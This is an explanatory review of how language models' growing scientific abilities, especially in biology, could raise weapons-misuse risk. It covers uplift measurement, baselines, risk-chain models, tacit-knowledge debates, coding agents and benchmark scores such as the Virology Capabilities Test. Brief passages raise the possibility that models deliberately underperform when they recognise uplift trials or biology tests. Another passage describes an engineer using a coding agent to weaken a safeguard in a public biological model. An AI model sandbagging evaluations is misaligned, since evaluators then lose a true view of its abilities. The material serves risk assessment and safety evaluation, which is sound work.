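# Scientific and engineering capability gains in language models and the misuse risks they create

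## Which scientific abilities raise concern, and how is their effect defined?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. Researchers use them to search the scientific literature, plan experiments, analyse data and work out why a laboratory procedure failed. The best models now score higher than specialists on many written biology tests. These abilities could speed up medicine and engineering, but they could also help a person cause harm that was previously beyond them, for example by making a biological or chemical weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, records that several major developers added protections to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

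Whether a model gives that kind of help depends on its users as well as on the model itself. Researchers, companies and governments have developed a few terms for the problem, though they do not always use them in the same way.

### Dual-use abilities

An ability is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. One example is working out why a cell culture failed. Laboratories grow living cells in flasks for many purposes, and the cells often die for reasons a beginner cannot see. A model that identifies the likely cause from a short description may save a week of work for a vaccine researcher, or for someone who wants healthy cells to grow a dangerous virus in them, and both could ask the question in identical words.

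*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces the term "dual-use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s for technologies that served both weapons of mass destruction and civilian industry. People now apply it more loosely, to anything with a good or neutral main purpose that someone could use to cause harm. The World Health Organization (WHO) also includes accidental harm in its *Piloting of the global guidance framework for the responsible use*. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) distinguishes biosafety, which deals with accidents in legitimate research, from biosecurity, which deals with the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents. Misuse of language models is mainly a biosecurity problem. Many scientists may not recognise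 when their own work has dual-use potential, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026).

The *Issue Brief* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists the biological abilities that the Forum considers warning signs. These are expert-level scientific reasoning (such as predicting the results of unpublished experiments), help with obtaining materials and equipment, help with design and with troubleshooting laboratory protocols, help with releasing a weapon, and research that a model carries out by itself. Legitimate laboratories would want all of these except help with release, so a developer cannot simply remove the worrying abilities and keep the useful ones.

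### CBRN threats and the focus on biology

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and threats. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) separates the four by how they injure. Chemical weapons poison the body. Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins that organisms make, to cause disease or death. Radiological weapons harm through ionising radiation or contamination, without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons release the energy of fission or fusion as blast, heat and radiation. The study, by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, covers only scenarios meant to cause at least 100 casualties.

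Most public evaluation concerns biology, partly because of the possible scale of harm. The amount of poison an attacker makes limits how many people it can injure, but a contagious pathogen multiplies and can spread to people who were never near the place of release. This argument does not apply to toxins, or to pathogens that do not spread from person to person, so the gravest concern is about agents that could start an epidemic.

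Materials are the other reason for the focus on biology. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which few states can produce and which those states guard. Much biological work, by contrast, relies on supplies and equipment that ordinary laboratories buy routinely, and Chan and colleagues point out that the materials and technology for weapons and for legitimate research often overlap. With fewer physical barriers, missing knowledge and skill make up more of the obstacle, and a language model might supply both. A drawback of the focus on biology is that other risks get less attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that chemical risks have received less evaluation, so a shortage of alarming results about chemistry is weak evidence that models are harmless there.

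### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than with the other resources they would have had, usually the internet. A model can produce alarming text and still give no uplift if the user could have found the same text in a library. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues therefore argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that safety research should ask less often whether a model ever produces dangerous content and more often whether it increases the harm its users can do.

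Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people attempt a laboratory task with the internet and 10 succeed, while another 100 attempt it with the internet and a model and 15 succeed. Researchers can express the uplift in two ways:

- as a difference: 15% − 10% = 5 percentage points
- as a ratio: 15% ÷ 10% = 1.5

The difference gives the number of extra successes, here five for every 100 attempts. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which gives the proportional change, because it has no units and can therefore be compared across tasks that researchers score differently.

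A ratio can mislead when the starting rate is tiny. If a model raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, the ratio is 5, but the difference is only 0.04 percentage points. If 20 people made the attempt, the model would add 0.008 expected successes. That might still matter if one success could kill a great many people, but readers can't tell from the ratio alone. When the starting rate is high, the ratio understates the change. A rise from 60% to 90% has the same ratio as a rise from 10% to 15%, but produces six times as many extra successes. Ratios also have a ceiling, because success rates can't exceed 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold ratio as an example of an effect that a trial should be large enough to detect, but if more than 20% of unaided people succeed, no model can produce a ratio that high.

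When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has made the impossible possible, and they would give it the highest level of scrutiny. That reasoning is sound if the true success rate without the model is zero, but a small trial cannot establish that it is. If 5% of people would succeed unaided, a comparison group of 20 will still contain no successes about 36% of the time (0.95^20). The ratio is also harder to interpret in the many studies that have experts grade written plans instead of counting successes. Raising a plan's grade from 2 to 4 out of 10 gives a ratio of 2, even though both plans may be unworkable.

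Organisations also define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several definitions. The research institute RAND has used the term for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute has tied it to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it rarely, to mean the improvement of one model version over another. Two headlines about uplift may therefore describe different measurements. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some such studies find that AI does not improve performance.

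### The choice of baseline

Every uplift figure depends on what the comparison group had. The table below uses invented numbers. The new model's users succeed 15% of the time in every row, and only the comparison group changes.

| Comparison group has | Their success rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks only | 3% | 12 points | 5.0 |
| The internet | 10% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| The internet and older models | 14% | 1 point | 1.07 |

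A developer that compares its new model with last year's models will nearly always report a small effect. Suppose people succeed at a task 10% of the time with the internet alone, and four successive models raise that to 13%, 16%, 19% and 22%. Each model adds only three points, but together they more than double the success rate, which no comparison between consecutive models would show. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this the "boiling frog" problem and advised companies and regulators to first decide how much total risk is tolerable, so that small increases cannot accumulate unnoticed.

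One remedy is to freeze the baseline. As of May 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI with the tools of 2021, while Amazon used whatever was publicly available at the time of testing. A frozen baseline measures the total change in people's abilities, but it is little help in estimating what withholding one particular model would achieve if an equally good one is already free to download.

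That narrower question is about marginal risk, the extra risk that releasing a model creates given what is already available. The idea has been most important in debates over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model that only reproduces inexpensive, accessible abilities adds minimal risk, but most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. Estimates of marginal risk should also account for defences. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) warns against assuming that a model behind a company's own interface is safe, because people can get round the interface's protections too.

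It has become hard even to arrange a comparison group that uses the internet without AI. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running uplift studies. They described AI tools spread through everyday software and a constant temptation for people in the comparison group to consult a model in secret. If some do, the group performs better than it would without AI, and any benefit from the model looks smaller than it is.

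### Knowledge, action, human performance and harm

Public discussion often fails to distinguish between what a model knows, what it can do as an agent, what a person achieves with it, and how likely harm is. Evidence about one is only partial evidence about the others.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, mostly measure knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, leading models score about 52% and expert virologists about 22%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). The test does not measure whether anyone could complete an experiment using the models' answers.

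An agent is a model that uses tools and carries out many steps by itself. Planning routines and access to specialised programs can make such a system more capable than the bare model inside it. Those programs include biological AI models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences rather than mainly from text. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which scripts written by an OpenAI model directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA, and the resulting sequences were correct. People had supplied the robot, the materials and the task.

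Measuring human performance requires a different kind of study, an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who do not. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the model on its own. If it does as well alone as with a person, the person has only been passing on its answers. People can also do worse with the model than it does alone, when they ask poor questions or trust a wrong reply. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, illustrates this with a trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Models of that period were already beating experts on biology benchmarks, yet access to them had no significant effect on whether participants completed the core tasks. About 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the model, though pictures might have helped it find their mistakes. Uplift trials measure the model together with its users' skill, which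 may improve even if the model doesn't change.

Harm also requires someone who wants to cause it, obtains the materials and a place to work, finishes the project and escapes detection. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that information alone may not overcome these practical obstacles. It therefore treats crossing a capability threshold (a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger protections) as a reason for further assessment or safeguards, not as a forecast of an attack.

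A model that knows less than experts is unlikely to teach a novice what only experts know, so low benchmark scores used to be reassuring. Since about 2025, developers' models have scored too high for that reassurance to hold, but high scores do not show that a novice can now succeed.

### Participants, settings and test versions

A novice is a person with little or no training in the relevant science, and an expert has doctoral-level training or equivalent experience in it. Studies set the cut-offs differently, which affects their results. Gupta and colleagues required their biology participants to have passed at least one relevant college course but excluded anyone with a degree in the field, while for nuclear topics they set no minimum. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask precise questions and judge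 the replies, whereas experts mostly gain speed and breadth. Well-funded state programmes may show a low ratio because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement there could matter more in absolute terms than a large one for a lone amateur.

The setting matters as much as the participants. Computer-based tasks, which scientific papers often call "in silico", are done entirely on a computer and include planning and data analysis. A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle living or chemical material. Work there also draws on tacit knowledge, which is skill people learn by doing and find hard to write down. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the phrase "real uplift" for improvements in the laboratory and treats gains in knowledge separately. In either setting, researchers usually cannot test the dangerous task itself, for legal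 and ethical reasons. They use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and must then argue that success at the stand-in predicts success at the dangerous task.

Evaluators also have to choose which version of a model to test. Public versions have safeguards to limit misuse: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, account monitoring and restricted access. A trial with a public version measures the model's ability and its refusals together, and how often the model refuses can change. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun to refuse far more requests while the team was still designing its study. Evaluators who want to measure the underlying ability therefore often use a safeguards-off model, a test version with some or all of the safeguards removed.

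A test run with safeguards off usually overstates what a misuser could get from the public version of the same model, provided the safeguards work. The result is much more accurate for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the model can remove its protections. Even with safeguards off, a test may not reveal everything a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises the possibility that a model underperforms when it recognises an uplift trial, so a low score could reflect the test conditions rather than a lack of ability.

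## How could a more capable model make a harmful project feasible?

A project meant to cause mass harm involves many tasks, and failure at any of them can end it. A model's improvement at one task creates a risk only if that task was among the obstacles stopping someone. The added danger therefore depends on which tasks the model makes easier, and for whom.

### Harm as a chain of steps

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, turned this idea into a simple mathematical model. In their risk chain, an actor starts with a harmful intention and must pass through N steps, each independent of the others, before a biological event takes place. The chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each step:

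P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

The table applies the formula to an invented project with five unnamed steps, A to E.

| Change | A | B | C | D | E | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0015 |
| C rises to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| A becomes certain | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Every step rises by half | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.0114 |

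Raising C from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies the total by four, while making A certain only doubles it, because half of all attempts already got past A. A model can therefore help a great deal with an easy step and add little risk. A general-purpose assistant might instead help a little with every step, as in the last row. Improving each of five steps by half multiplies the total by about 7.6 (1.5^5), but this is difficult for evaluators to detect because a trial of any single step would find only a modest effect.

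If nearly everyone fails at one step of a project and a model can't help with that step, the chance of completing the project stays close to zero, however much the model helps with the others. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) made a similar argument, that access to information is one part of the chain leading to harm and nobody had yet worked out in detail how better access would change the likelihood of that harm.

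Sandberg and Nelson asked whether the greater threat comes from the many actors with few resources or the small number who are well resourced. They assumed that an actor's chance of completing each step in a harmful project follows an S-shaped curve, close to zero for weak actors and close to one for powerful ones, and that a small number of actors hold far more power than the rest. Under these assumptions, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. If the project has fewer steps, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

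A model that carried out whole steps of a harmful project would leave fewer for its user to complete, which could shift most of the expected successes from strong actors to weak ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak actor has a 0.2 chance of completing each step and a strong actor has a 0.8 chance, and that there are 100 weak actors for every strong one. If the user must complete five steps, a strong actor is 4^5, or 1,024, times as likely to finish as a weak one, so strong actors account for about ten times as many expected successes as weak actors. If the model reduces the user's share to two steps, a strong actor is only 16 times as likely to finish, and weak actors account for about six times as many expected successes as strong ones.

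### Where the simple model goes wrong

The steps of a real project are rarely independent, because the same person or team attempts all of them. Suppose half of a population can pass step A and half can pass step B. A quarter can pass both if the two abilities are unrelated, but half can if the same people have both abilities. Multiplying average success rates can therefore understate the danger from the most able people.

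The formula also allows only one attempt at each step. With ten independent tries at step C, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.65 (1 − 0.9^10), and the chance of completing the whole project rises from 0.0015 to nearly 0.01. Retrying helps only if a failed try uses few resources, is recognizable as a failure, and does not attract attention. Ten tries that repeat the same unnoticed mistake are no more likely to succeed than one. A model that is good at troubleshooting might therefore matter more for later tries than for the first, because it could make retrying worthwhile.

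P is also the chance that a single project succeeds. The expected number of successes is P multiplied by the number of projects, and a model could change that number too. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) points out that AI assistance may lead more people to try a laboratory feat by making it look more achievable. If four times as many equally able people tried, the expected number of successes would rise as much as if each person's chance quadrupled. The rise would be smaller if the newcomers were less able than those who would have tried anyway. Uplift trials cannot measure how a model changes the number of people who try, because the researchers decide how many take part.

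Steps also differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest step limits actors most. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) uses this point to argue that the spread of biotechnology and AI to ordinary people matters little. Montague claims that one step towards a new agent with global effects is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it, because it depends on real-world data that reasoning cannot replace, and that only well-resourced programmes could complete it. Montague gives no measurement to support the figure, and the argument does not cover smaller attacks. Montague also credits Sandberg and Nelson with the view that small actors pose most of the danger, which is the reverse of their main result.

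### Raising the floor and raising the ceiling

Researchers describe two ways better models can lead to greater harm. Models can raise the floor by letting more people do what experts already can, which improves weak actors' chances of completing the risk chain. They can also raise the ceiling by letting experts do what nobody could do before, which can make a completed chain more destructive.

In 2023, Sandbrink used a similar distinction to separate language models from biological AI models. Language models would mainly raise the floor, because they can gather knowledge from many sources, adapt it to a beginner and mention things the beginner did not know to ask about. Biological AI models would mainly raise the ceiling, by helping skilled scientists design proteins and perhaps eventually whole organisms. A higher ceiling might also make governments more interested in biological weapons.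 According to Sandbrink, the United States never included the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s in its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops. More predictable weapons would weaken that reason for restraint. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time.

A model can expand what novices are able to do without any new science. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains that a model may only need to reduce the expertise that existing methods require. This kind of help is easier to study than help with something no one has done before, because experts already know what success at an established task looks like and can grade a novice's work against it.

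Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills and facilities to act on the same information. Insiders already have legitimate access to a laboratory and can bypass checks on identity and authorisation, so protections built into a model do less to stop them.

### Whether experts gain first

Some people who work on these risks think trained people deserve more attention than the untrained loner with a chatbot often pictured in public debate. Experts know which questions to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they can use each advance before novices can. By the time an untrained person can finish a difficult project with a model's help, people with partial training will have been using similar help to fill narrower gaps for some time. A developer that waited for novices to succeed before adding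 protections would then act too late. Some past attackers had scientific training. The lead scientist of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make biological weapons, had a doctorate in virology, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher.

Novices, however, far outnumber experts. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would commit mass murder if given the means. A country of 300 million people would contain about 300 of them. If 200,000 of its people have doctorates in biology, the expected number among those is 0.2. An expert would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose equal danger. This would require an expert to be about 4.3 times as likely to succeed at each step of a five-step project, or nearly 39 times as likely at each step of a two-step project.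 Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many hard steps remain once a model is helping. The calculation also assumes that experts are no more likely than other people to want to cause harm, and that an expert's success would be no worse than a novice's.

Recent evidence about who poses the threat is mixed. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists, who saw AI's chief threat as a lower barrier to entry for less-skilled actors and states. The same article describes five cases, disrupted by Anthropic between December 2025 and August 2026, of people using its models in ways that could support weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with work that enhances dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence of serious dual-use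 research linked to "state actors of concern", not as a sign of imminent attack. The survey measures opinion, and five cases that one company noticed cannot show who misuses models in general. A professional's technical requests may be easier to spot than a beginner's.

Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that partly trained people may see the largest early gains, rather than novices or experts. A trial that included only novices, such as the one Active Site ran in a laboratory in 2025, would miss those gains, but trials with trained scientists could detect them.

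### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Predictions that biology would soon be easy are older than language models. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 critique, quotes a claim from a 2003 article that the home molecular laboratory was close, and a vision from a 2008 article of people of average intelligence creating new organisms in their garages. The critique treats the supposed benefit to bioterrorists as a myth. People who doubt that AI will make it easy to develop biological weapons often point to the tacit knowledge that laboratory work requires.

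Much of the historical evidence comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who interviewed former weapons scientists from the US and Soviet programmes. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet facility that opened in the 1970s with leading virologists on its staff. The virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists from another facility trained them. American scientists, who had no such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades. Expertise with one organism helped little with another, so programmes that switched organisms after a failure largely had to start again. She judges that only these two states succeeded in developing biological weapons, and that their success was limited.

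Some of what the scientists knew was hard to put into words. She observes that biologists may say cells look happy without being able to explain what they see. People may not realise that they have such knowledge. When she asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could do the same work, they first said it would be easy. After she took them through it stage by stage, they concluded that it would not be.

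*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) traces the success and failure of bioweapons programmes to management, the organisation of work and the social environment, as well as to skill. These other factors held back the smaller programmes of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo as they did the larger ones, and secrecy made them worse by restricting the spread of knowledge. In a later book with the same title, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) concludes that the American programme progressed scientifically but failed operationally, and that the Soviet one failed at integration. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, recipes and equipment were not enough. According to George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not expect AI to remove the barrier, because new tools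 require new expertise to solve the problems they create.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that the need for tacit knowledge is a less reliable barrier than people assume. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay about their paper, explains their reasoning. Knowledge is no longer tacit once someone has put it into words. Much of what people call tacit knowledge breaks down into separate abilities, such as choosing between alternatives or diagnosing failures, and a model may be able to give guidance on each. Brent and McKelvey's main example is a lone attacker without scientific training who learned demanding chemical work from the internet, correcting mistakes along the way. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a test task and judged the guidance accurate.

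This evidence has gaps. One success does not show how many people tried and gave up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument rests partly on the unpredictability of living material, which chemistry lacks. The conversations with models did not test whether a person could follow the guidance in a laboratory. The attacker also succeeded without a language model. If untrained people can get that far with the internet alone, the barrier is lower than sceptics think, but a model would add less.

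The historical evidence has weaknesses too. States wanted weapons that their armed forces could store and rely on, which is a higher standard than a terrorist might set. Most of the work in their programmes also predates modern biotechnology.

Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as the feel of using a pipette. Weak tacit knowledge is what someone could put into words but nobody has properly documented, such as small changes to a protocol. Communal tacit knowledge arises when specialists in different fields combine what they know. A model could plausibly supply the undocumented details and draw on several specialisms at once, but its user would still have to practise the handwork, although laboratory robots might eventually take over some of it. Sandbrink thinks tailored advice from a model might have helped Aum Shinrikyo's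 lead scientist, who had relevant written protocols and still failed. If AI systems let a few people do the work of many, they could also reduce the need to run a large team in secret, which is difficult. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) suggests that models may already be lowering the barriers of expertise and tacit knowledge, but its tasks took place on a computer and required no bodily skill.

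### Coding agents and biological AI models

Work done entirely on a computer doesn't require manual skill, but using many advanced biological AI models has required expertise in both biology and computing. Users have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret technical results. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published in April 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that this obstacle is shrinking. They contend that agents able to write and run software are blurring the line between language models, which help less skilled people do more, and biological models, which extend what the most skilled people can do.

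An agent can operate a biological model for someone who does not know how to, and it can help an expert try many more designs. Agents may also help people build new models or alter existing ones, including by weakening their safeguards. Building a biological model can already take little labour. Three graduate students created Boltz-1 in four months, and it matches the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 at predicting the structures of biological molecules.

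There is some evidence that agents can operate biological tools. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven agents and found that they could handle initial interactions with such tools. Lee and colleagues recommend separate tests of whether agents can design anything with the tools.

Righetti and colleagues ran a small experiment in altering a model. Lukosiute, who had no background in biology but had worked as an AI engineer, used a coding agent to weaken a safeguard in a public biological model over a weekend. The experiment does not show that someone without expertise in biology or AI could do the same. It had no comparison group, and the altered model's improvement on new test data was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Righetti and colleagues consider the resulting risk low because other public models already perform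 better.

A lack of data may limit how much agents can help people build new models. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The database of protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. If a harmful ability depends on data that do not yet exist, getting those data is the hardest step, and easier coding helps little. Righetti and colleagues think data may well be a strong constraint, but they are unsure, because some narrow abilities might need only small amounts and because companies and research funders are paying for more.

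The Frontier Model Forum warns that testing a language model and a biological model separately can miss what the two make possible together. Righetti and colleagues report that in April 2026 most leading developers tested whether their language models gave out dual-use biological information or helped people operate biological models. They saw no sign of systematic tests of whether the language models helped people alter or build biological models.

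## How far have models' abilities in science and engineering grown?

By late 2026, the best language models answered practical laboratory questions more accurately than the specialists who took the same tests. Working as agents, they could also program laboratory robots and rebuild published biological AI models. But progress within biology has been uneven, and OpenAI's newest flagship model scores lower than earlier ones on some tests.

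Many of the published figures on models' biology abilities come from SecureBio, a US research organisation that works on pandemic prevention and tests new models for developers before release. It runs each benchmark with identical settings and publishes the scores on a dashboard, which covers more than three years of models from nine companies.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Many earlier biology benchmarks tested whether a model could recall facts, but laboratory work also depends on troubleshooting, which draws heavily on tacit knowledge. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure whether models can help with troubleshooting.

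SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. They cover methods with dual-use potential and others closely related to them. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

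Virologists then took the test, each answering only questions in the areas they had named as their strongest. They averaged 22.1%, even with internet access, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

The experts did so badly partly because of how the test is scored. In a multiple-response question, the test-taker sees several statements and must select all the correct ones, with no credit for a partly right answer. Suppose every question has five statements and people judge each one independently. Someone who judges 74% of the statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions right (0.74^5), which is close to the virologists' score. Someone who judges 91% correctly would get about 62% (0.91^5), which is close to the best current model's score. The model's score is nearly three times the experts', but the gap in underlying knowledge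 may be much smaller.

Another explanation, from SecureBio, is that each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and one virologist working alone often fails to reach the same view. A language model has learned from the writings of the whole field, so it may be unusually good at predicting what a group of specialists would say. A model that beats the average virologist on the VCT has therefore beaten one person working without colleagues, who in a real laboratory would probably have asked several others for advice.

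### Scores since 2025

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. When SecureBio published the VCT in 2025, OpenAI's o3 led with 43.8% and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outscored every virologist who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for that model, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published in December 2026, gives the latest score, about 61%.

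| Model | Year | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 2024 | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | about 61% |

The best score rose by about eight points in the year between o3 and GPT-5.5 and by about nine more in the next seven months, so progress on this test, at least, shows no sign of slowing.

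Results on SecureBio's other knowledge tests are less clear-cut. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that an expert panel considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work on pathogens that experts judged especially open to misuse. World-Class Biology has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio grades the free-text answers against lists of points that each answer must include and points it must not.

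OpenAI's models improved on most of these tests up to the summer of 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on molecular biology, 64.7% on human pathogens and 53.2% on World-Class Biology. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 60% on molecular biology and 68% on World-Class Biology, both higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested. GPT-6.2 Astra then improved modestly on human pathogens but scored lower on the other two tests. SecureBio calls the changes mixed and sees no distinct step change in biological ability.

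Small changes in these scores deserve caution. In April, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World-Class Biology, but its report on GPT-5.6 Sol put the newer model's 68% about nine points ahead, which implies a score of roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. The April figure was for a pre-release version, so a change in the model or in how SecureBio ran it could explain the difference of about six points, which is twice GPT-6.2 Astra's three-point gain on the VCT. SecureBio's published margins of error, such as ±0.3 points for GPT-5.5 on the VCT, are also too small to account for the choice of questions. If the VCT's 322 questions are a random sample of the problems a virologist might meet, the standard error for a score of 52% is about 2.8 points. Comparisons between models are more reliable than that suggests, because the models answer the same questions.

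OpenAI's own biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra also show little change. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the company's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that scores fell slightly on the tests for OpenAI's "High" level of biological ability and rose slightly on those for the "Critical" level above it. Mowshowitz worries that the model may have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, but this concern applies to recent models generally and was not prompted by anything unusual in the biology scores.

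### Refusals and shortcuts

Models refuse to answer some questions in these tests, so evaluators have to decide how to count the refusals. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the remaining 60 right. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score is 36%. A refusal-corrected score leaves them out, which gives 60%.

The corrected score is usually the better guide to what a model knows but, as SecureBio points out about its GPT-6.2 Astra results, a poor guide to how much help an ordinary user would get from the public version. It can also be a misleading measure of ability when a model refuses many questions, because those questions may be harder or easier than the rest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5 on the human pathogen test, but Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused almost none, so the two scores are based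 on very different sets of questions. SecureBio marks scores with many refusals on its charts so that readers don't give them too much weight.

Another source of error is shortcuts, which are ways to reach the right answer without knowing the subject. For example, if correct options tended to be longer and more carefully worded than incorrect ones, a model could learn to pick them without understanding any virology. SecureBio has therefore made a second version of the VCT that is more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, roughly three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra each time. If shortcuts had produced much of its original score, GPT-6.2 Astra should have scored lower on the second version, unless the new questions were easier in other ways.

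### LAB-Bench and ProtocolQA

Before the VCT, the most widely used test of practical biology was LAB-Bench (the Language Agent Biology Benchmark), which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024. Developers mostly use parts of it. Some questions concern DNA sequences or plans for cloning (copying a chosen piece of DNA). In another part, ProtocolQA, the model reads a laboratory protocol that contains an error and has to find a correction that would fix the result.

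Models improved so fast on LAB-Bench that it soon stopped being useful for comparing the best ones. Epoch AI found it largely saturated, meaning that those models score close to the maximum. Most other public question sets on biological risk are also largely saturated, with the VCT as the main exception.

OpenAI made ProtocolQA harder by removing the answer options, so models have to write their own corrections. In results OpenAI published in 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 44% on this version, while experts scored 54%. By then, OpenAI's models had outscored nearly all virologists on the VCT for about a year. These results are compatible because the tests differ in their questions, their scoring and the experts who set the baseline. Someone who saw only one of the comparisons could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how models compare with experts at troubleshooting in general.

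Developers have often published too little detail for readers to judge their models' benchmark scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against a list of details a good report should disclose. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, at least in part, for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any biological or chemical test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

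### Agents that build and use biological tools

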